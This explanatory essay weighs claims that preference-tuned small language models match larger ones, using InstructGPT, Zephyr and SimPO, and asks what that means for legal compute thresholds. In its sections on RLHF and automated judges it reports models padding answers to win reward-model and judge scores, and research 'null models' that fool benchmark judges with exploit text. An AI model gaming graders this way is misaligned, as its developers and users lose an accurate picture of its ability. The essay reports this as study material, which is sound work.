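# When preference tuning lets small models match larger ones, and what that means for compute thresholds

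## What training compute is and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to pick out the models that need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets the cutoff at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 (2025) sets it at 10²⁶. These cutoffs, called *compute thresholds*, are based on the idea that more training compute generally makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm.

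Some results seem to conflict with that reasoning. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a version with only 1.3 billion parameters on human judgements, and people preferred its answers to those of the full-sized GPT-3. If a model about a hundredth the size of another can win such a comparison, training compute may be the wrong measure for a law to sort models by. That depends on what the small model matched and what its training actually required.

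### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a text collection in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about seven-tenths of a word. In training, the computer runs the model to predict the next token, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

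Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal parts. FLOP measure an amount of computation, not its speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares this amount to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU threshold.

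Nobody has to tally the operations one by one, because a simple estimate does nearly as well:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to find how the parameter should change takes about four more. The estimate ignores attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts attention at typically under a tenth of the total for models of that period.

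OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The GPT-3 paper reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the reported total is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The two figures agree, but they aren't independent because OpenAI used the same formula.

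An independent estimate has to start from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed they actually reached (usually 20 to 60 percent). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That error is tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

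Parameter count is only one factor in training compute, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. The table applies the same formula to four models. The figures for Qwen3-4B and Trinity Large come from *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. Both models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and modify their parameters.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with GPT-3 |
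|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3-billion version | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1/132 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 times |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 times |

Trinity Large uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction. Qwen3-4B has a forty-fourth of GPT-3's parameters and took nearly three times its compute, so if it beats GPT-3 at something, that is no case of less computation beating more. (Small models do stay under the legal lines, all the same. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 4 billion parameters, a developer would need more than 400 trillion tokens.)

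GPT-3 is also easier to match than its size suggests, because it has 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated how much text a model of each size should be trained on to make the best use of a given compute budget. For 175 billion parameters, one of its methods gave 4.3 trillion tokens and another gave 12 trillion.

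### The stages of training

*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not especially likely to answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model further on examples of good answers.

*Preference tuning* uses comparisons instead of examples. In the method Ouyang and colleagues used, people rank several answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings. The language model then trains by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

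*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. It can replace human-written examples in fine-tuning.

Tuning has taken little compute compared with pretraining. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised fine-tuning of OpenAI's largest tuned model and 60 for its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error step, which together are under 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's pretraining. For Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues make what they call an educated guess of about 1 percent for supervised fine-tuning. But they put the share at roughly 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers used the later training stages to improve its step-by-step reasoning.

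Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token than the factor of six implies, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two operations per parameter for generating each token. If the method compares the model with a frozen earlier copy, the paper adds two more for running that copy, which brings the total to ten.

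### What a scaling law predicts

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many training runs. They predict *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows power laws. Given enough data, each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent. When the developer divides a compute budget well between parameters and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21 percent. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the right token a 5 percent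 chance, and a loss 21 percent lower means about 9 percent.

These improvements in average test loss are regular and rather modest, and people don't buy or fear language models because of their average loss. Later work has changed the advice on how to divide a compute budget, but scaling laws still mostly predict test loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still describes the best-understood laws as laws about test loss.

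Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts loss well, predicts average scores over many tasks less well, and does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which performance fell for a while as models grew, and others on which ability seemed to jump. Some of the jumps come from the scoring, because a mathematics answer is marked either right or wrong while the underlying loss improves gradually. Heim and Koessler also point out that the scaling curves relate performance only to pretraining compute. The curves therefore can't be used to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will add.

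The argument for a compute threshold depends on three correlations: compute with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. All three are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The correlation between compute and loss is the best established. Results about small tuned models mostly concern the correlation between loss and capabilities, which was already loose.

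### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators accept training compute as a crude proxy largely because better measures come too late. No one can test a model's capabilities until it is trained or count its users until it is released, but a developer can estimate its training compute as 6ND from its plans. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says that developers allocate compute for large training runs upfront, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

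Outsiders can also check a model's training compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can estimate compute from that without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a low rental price for the chips and leaving out staff and experiments. The Commission's estimate for 10²⁵ is tens of millions of euros. A university group or small start-up is therefore unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. SB 53's opening findings include the aim of not "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are, and whether outsiders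 can verify them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a more practical reason, in explaining why the Commission also uses a much lower compute threshold to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure, so the Commission can set one threshold instead of two. In the same paragraph, the Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

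Small-model results most challenge Heim and Koessler's remaining reason, which is that compute is hard to game because a developer who cuts it will generally end up with a weaker model. They claim this only for a given architecture and training algorithm, and fine-tuning and distillation change the training. If a developer could use these methods to recover all the capability lost in a hundredfold cut to pretraining, with 1 percent of the compute, the argument would fail. If the methods recover only part of that capability, whether the argument holds depends on which part.

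### Preference and capability

Suppose one accountant writes warm, clear letters and answers the same day, while another sends terse notes three weeks late but knows how to settle an inheritance spread over three countries. Most clients have one salary and no foreign relatives, so they will reasonably prefer the first accountant. How much more often they do so is a *preference gap*. It doesn't show the *capability gap*, which is the difference in which tasks each accountant can do at all, such as settling the inheritance.

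Language models show the same split between what people prefer and what a model can do. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference tuning lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, even though people liked the tuned models' answers better. (Mixing some pretraining text back in removed much of the loss.) Untuned GPT-3 could also do some of the tasks that the tuned models did, such as answering questions about code, but it needed more careful prompting. In such cases tuning had made an existing ability easier to use. For a law concerned with weapons or hacking, the gap in capability matters most, because a determined user will put up with a model that is less pleasant to use.

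Any report that a small model has equalled a large one therefore raises three questions:

1. What did the small model match? It may have been people's liking for its answers, a score on one kind of test, or performance across many unrelated tasks.
2. Did anyone tune the larger model too? People preferred the full-sized GPT-3 with tuning to the same model without it 85 percent of the time, so a tuned small model set against an untuned large one measures tuning and size together.
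3. Whose compute did the count leave out? A student's training bill normally omits the teacher's. Erben and colleagues work through the case of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Its preference tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny addition to the 4 × 10²⁵ behind the original model. But a pool of outside models had written many of the answers it learned from, and another capable model had graded them, and neither figure includes the cost of training any of those.

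## Human comparisons: a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred to one of 175 billion

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by preference-tuning GPT-3 at three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3. These models are long obsolete, but the way OpenAI tuned them largely explains what the smallest one did and didn't gain.

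### How preference tuning works

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the model to imitate. This teaches the model to respond to a request with an answer. But good demonstrations take a long time to write, and imitation gives poor ones as much weight as good ones.

Comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a person can often say which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. So the next step is to have people rank the fine-tuned model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs.

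The pairs train the reward model. This is a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number (the reward) instead of probabilities for the next token. For a request x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that people will prefer the first answer. Suppose a labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1), or 73 percent, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 27 percent and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which raises A's reward and lowers B's.

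The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both doesn't change the result, so the scale has no natural zero. A reward model can therefore learn which of two answers is better without learning whether either is good.

In the last stage, the language model answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage needs no further human labels, because the reward model scores the answers in place of people. Training a reward model and using it in this way is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

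That is also its weakness. A reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones that people ranked. Zhao gives the example of labellers who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model may learn that length is a sign of quality, and the language model then learns to pad. To limit this, the training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximizes the average of

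r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.)

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training makes an answer a thousand times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14. People would choose an answer with a 0.14 lead in reward about 53 percent of the time, so a small improvement is enough to offset the penalty for a large change in the model. The researchers also tried no penalty and a penalty a hundred times stronger, and people rated the results of both poorly.

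### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because it keeps several models in memory, including a *value model* that estimates how much reward to expect, and must generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a much simpler calculation has the same goal.

Take the quantity that RLHF maximizes and ask what the best possible model would look like. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is only true if r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] has the same value for every answer to a given request. Solving for π gives

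π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives two answers a 50 percent chance each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, then the best model gives them 73 and 27 percent. With β at 0.5, a weaker penalty, it gives them 88 and 12.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, as a formula for the reward:

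r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute directly. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model, with the largest changes for pairs the model ranks most wrongly. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, value model or newly generated answers, but it needs a frozen copy of the starting model to supply π₀.

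Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the DPO model's output to the PPO model's 58 percent of the time. A drawback of DPO is that it learns only from the pairs in its dataset, whereas RLHF can score new outputs the model generates during training.

The formula for the best model also suggests a limit on what preference tuning can add to a model's abilities. It reweights the starting model's own answers, so an answer with zero probability at the start still has zero at the end. That limit alone rules out very little, because language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, and with β at 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

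In practice, sampling is a tighter limit. PPO can strengthen an answer only after the model has produced it, and each InstructGPT model produced 256,000 answers in this stage. If a model would write a correct proof once in a billion attempts, the proof will almost certainly not be among those answers, so it won't be rewarded. Training might still reach the proof gradually, by first making a useful partial step more common. But a run of this length will mostly favour answers the model could already give.

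### An earlier result on summaries

Several of the same OpenAI researchers had already found that a small tuned model could beat a larger one on a single task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using about 65,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, with supervised fine-tuning only, the figure was 43 percent.

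The two models were not compared directly. If the formula behind the reward model holds, those scores imply that the small one would have been preferred about 67 percent of the time.

This comparison was fairer than the InstructGPT one in an important respect, because the researchers had fine-tuned the larger model for the task. But they had trained it to imitate summaries by ordinary Reddit posters, which people liked less than those of the small preference-tuned model. A bigger model imitates more faithfully, so the extra size brought its summaries closer to the posters' rather than to what people preferred.

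Part of the advantage also came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning to length. Size still mattered too, since a 6.7-billion-parameter model preference-tuned in the same way did significantly better than the 1.3-billion one.

### The InstructGPT experiment

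InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts. Most of the other prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models. Over 96 percent of the data was in English.

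Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose requests appeared nowhere in the training data. They scored each model by how often labellers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning only. Plain GPT-3 scored lowest. It did better with a carefully written prompt containing examples, better again with supervised fine-tuning, and best with preference tuning. The preference-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored higher than plain GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, even when the larger model was given the carefully written prompt.

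In direct comparisons between some of the largest models, the tuned 175-billion-parameter model won 85 percent of the time against plain GPT-3 (give or take 3 points) and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had the prompt (give or take 4). Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prompt. The two win rates correspond to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 on the reward scale, so by that measure the prompt alone closed nearly half the gap, without changing any parameters.

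The preference itself looks solid. A separate group of labellers, who had neither produced training data nor taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured GPT-3. When the researchers trained reward models on four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the labellers they were trained on. The labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, about 73 percent.

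### What the small model matched

In the headline comparison, people preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to an untuned 175-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the small model beat a 175-billion model given either kind of tuning. Tuning the large model added less than 2 percent to its training compute, so a developer who has already pretrained such a model has little reason not to tune it.

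An untuned model can also lose for reasons that have little to do with ability. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Plain GPT-3 responds with three more writing assignments, also in French. That is a sensible continuation, since a page with one writing exercise on it may well have others, but it's useless to someone who wanted a story about a frog. The tuned model of the same size writes the story. (The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference.)

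Ouyang and colleagues conclude that tuning made their models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. That is right about helpfulness, but the difference is so large partly because size does little to stop a model from treating an instruction as text to continue. A model with 175 billion parameters can still continue an instruction as if it were the start of a worksheet, and a small amount of tuning corrects that.

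The requests were also fairly undemanding. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of them, and half the test prompts were no longer than 49 tokens, or about 35 words. One sample request asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The researchers also generally told labellers to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. So the comparison left out many of the cases where a large model's extra knowledge might have helped.

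The paper's test scores give a better idea of the capability gap. The table shows results for prompts that included a few worked examples, which help an untuned model identify the task. The tuned models are the final InstructGPT versions, which had pretraining text mixed into the last stage of training. Scores are out of 100. They measure overlap with the correct answer for the reading tests and with a human translation for translation.

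| Test | 1.3B plain | 1.3B tuned | 175B plain | 175B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading that requires some arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a text) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

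The tuned small model scores below the untuned large one in every row. Tuning closed 0.9 points of the 24-point gap on HellaSwag and about a third of the gap on QuAC, but it widened the gap on DROP and translation. The people who preferred the small model's answers were judging something these tests hardly measure, so the scores don't contradict their preference.

Ouyang and colleagues would reply that the tests are unrepresentative. Question answering and classification, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18 percent of what their customers wanted. That is a good argument for a company deciding which model to sell, but a weaker one for a regulator, who has to worry about the rare user with a difficult and dangerous task.

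*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports an even larger gap in favor of the bigger model. The task was to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. Plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, while InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Tuning did not help at the largest size either, where InstructGPT scored 35.6 percent. The task is narrow, but it requires following an instruction, which InstructGPT was tuned to do.

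Truthfulness improved for most of the tuned models, but not for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that includes many popular misconceptions, human judges rated it slightly below plain GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and coauthors wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often" and thanked two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains.

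### What the small model's training required

Pretraining the 1.3-billion model took only 1/132 as much compute as pretraining the full-sized GPT-3. But the small model learned people's preferences indirectly, from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI used this reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT because larger ones were unstable and took a lot of compute to run.

That reward model began as a pretrained GPT-3 model. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, more than four times as much as pretraining the small model it was used to tune. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it required no additional pretraining.

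Preference tuning adds very little compute. Ouyang and colleagues don't give a figure for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but we can make a rough estimate. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, and scaling that down in proportion to model size gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The reward and value models were no smaller when the model being tuned was small, so their compute is counted separately. Running them over 256,000 answers of at most 2,000 tokens each, including the prompt, adds up to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total is under 3 percent of the compute used to pretrain the small model.

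| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the 1.3-billion model | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Pretraining the 6-billion reward model | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Tuning the 1.3-billion model (rough estimate) | 0.006 × 10²² |
| Total | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Pretraining GPT-3 at 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

With the reward model included, the small model needed about 1/24 of GPT-3's compute instead of 1/132. That is still a small fraction, and arguably not all of the reward model's compute should count towards the small model's total. OpenAI had already trained the 6-billion-parameter model for other purposes, and one reward model can be used to train any number of other models. But a developer starting from nothing would have had to train that model or get it from someone else. A law's rules for adding up compute would determine how much of this counts. No law's FLOP count would include the work of the 40 contractors who supplied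 the judgements the reward model was trained on.

A reward model doesn't have to be larger than the model it helps train. In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues used reward models the same size as the models they were tuning, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model still beat one ten times larger. But the study covered only one task, and a reward model for all kinds of requests has more to learn.

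DPO removes the reward model, but a larger model can still contribute through the data. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public set of 170,000 dialogues, each ending with two answers and a record of which one a person had preferred. Both answers came from what the paper describes as "a large (although unknown) language model", so nobody could have included that model's training compute in the tuned model's total.

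## Automated judges and chat leaderboards: what a win rate measures

OpenAI paid contractors to produce the comparisons used for InstructGPT. Since 2023, developers have relied heavily on cheaper judgements from strong language models and from members of the public who vote without pay. Several well-known claims that a small tuned model equalled a large one are based on scores from these judges.

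### How judgements become scores

AlpacaEval is an automated test with 805 fixed requests. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the model under test and a baseline model both answer every request. A judge model then gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. In AlpacaEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. MT-Bench, another automated test, consists of 80 two-turn conversations. GPT-4 gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10, without comparing it to a baseline.

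Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, uses people. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. This is the reward model's formula in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 rating points.

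On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 1,527. Granite 4.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had a rating of 1,305. With a 222-point lead, the probability that a visitor prefers Gemini's answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−222/400)), or 78 percent, so Granite would win more than one vote in five. Gemini led the second-place model by 7 points, which gives it a 51 percent chance of winning a vote between the two.

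The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But it gives each model a single score that covers all kinds of requests. If one model writes better letters and another writes better code, their order depends on how many visitors ask for letters and how many ask for code.

### Zephyr and the length of answers

In 2023, a small model seemed to outperform one ten times its size. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then applied DPO using GPT-4's ratings of four answers to each of 64,000 requests. They compared the resulting model with Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human feedback.

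| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval, first version (win rate) | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 61.4% | 69.8% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 62.0% | 67.3% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 57.4% | 44.9% |

This comparison is fairer than the one between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3 because both models had been tuned. Zephyr won on MT-Bench and was more truthful, and the gap on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error. But Zephyr was 8 points behind on MMLU, and Tunstall and colleagues note that larger models did better on some of the tests that depend on knowledge. Zephyr also did much worse than the leading proprietary models on the mathematics and coding parts of MT-Bench.

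The tuning took little compute, at most 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run (two to four hours on 16 A100 chips). That figure leaves out GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which supplied the dialogues and the ratings. GPT-4 was also the judge in both chat tests, so Zephyr was scored by a model whose ratings it had been tuned on. Human voters reversed the order of the two models, placing Llama 2 Chat 70B 378th and Zephyr 399th of 427 models on the arena in November 2026.

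Judge models also favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues showed this by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself on AlpacaEval, where its normal answers score 50 percent by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible, although its abilities were the same.

To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions:

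P(win) = σ(m + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ is the difficulty of the request for the baseline. φ and ψ are fitted weights. The tanh function levels off because a tenth extra paragraph adds less to the chance of winning than the first. Setting Δ to zero then estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

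With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent depending on its instructions. The correction also raised the rank correlation with the arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98.

The models that fell furthest in the corrected ranking were open models with preference tuning. One was a version of Mistral 7B that submitted the best of 16 attempts at each answer. It originally had a win rate of 34.9 percent, more than double the 15.8 percent of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction, it scored 30.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 30.2 percent. Most of the small model's apparent lead had come from length, and it used 16 times the usual inference compute to reach the tie.

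The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the corrected win rate of a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still ranged from 23 to 29 percent, depending on the requested length.

### SimPO and the cost of a higher win rate

The next set of results is harder to explain by length. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) changed DPO to score an answer by its average log probability per token. This removes both the need for a frozen copy of the starting model and an incentive to write longer answers. The table gives the paper's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 next to the same models' places on the arena two years later.

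| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 72.4% | 314 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 264 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1% | 324 |
| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 44.7% | not listed |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 268 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 316 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.0% | 347 |

The automated judge rated a 9-billion-parameter model well above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best models of early 2024, but arena voters rated it below both and about level with Llama 3 70B. Tuning with SimPO did lift the model, Gemma 2 9B, from 36th to 25th on the arena leaderboard in September 2024, which made it the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters. But the gain was much smaller than we would expect from the automated score.

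Meng and colleagues also checked whether the models' abilities had changed. Gemma's win rate rose 21 points, but its scores on two ability tests hardly changed, going from 87.4 to 88.0 percent on school mathematics problems and from 72.7 to 72.2 percent on MMLU.

Llama 3 8B did worse. After users complained about a later released version, Meng and colleagues tested it. Its win rate had risen from 26.0 to 53.7 percent, but its mathematics score had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4 and its MMLU score from 61.7 to 54.9. Training with half the step size preserved nearly all of the mathematics score but gave a win rate of 44.6 percent, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have chosen the version with the lower mathematics score.

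In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) plotted win rate against general ability for four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They tuned each with DPO, SimPO and a method of their own, and measured ability as average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. For each model size, the table shows the highest win rate they report with DPO or their own method, and the accuracy of that version.

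| Parameters | Highest win rate | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1% | 34.1% |
| 360 million | 71.8% | 35.0% |
| 1 billion | 67.3% | 43.9% |
| 8 billion | 64.5% | 57.4% |

Random guessing on these ten tests would score about 29 percent, so the smallest model did little better than chance. Yet it beat its opponent about as reliably as the largest model did. Each model's opponent was itself before preference tuning, so the win rates can't be compared between sizes. Within each size, a higher win rate could also come with lower accuracy. Of the 8-billion-parameter versions tuned with DPO, the most accurate scored 59.2 percent, nearly 2 points more than the one with the highest win rate.

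Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO. That may be because they used smaller models and trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a memory-saving method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

A model can get a high score from a judge model without being able to read the request. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same irrelevant text whatever the request. With text designed to exploit the judge, these got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model had 57.5 percent, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Text that was merely self-praise won less than 1 percent of the time. Nothing suggests that Zephyr or the SimPO models won by exploiting the judge this way, but the result shows that a high win rate can't be treated as proof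 of ability without looking at the answers.

### Voters and the arena

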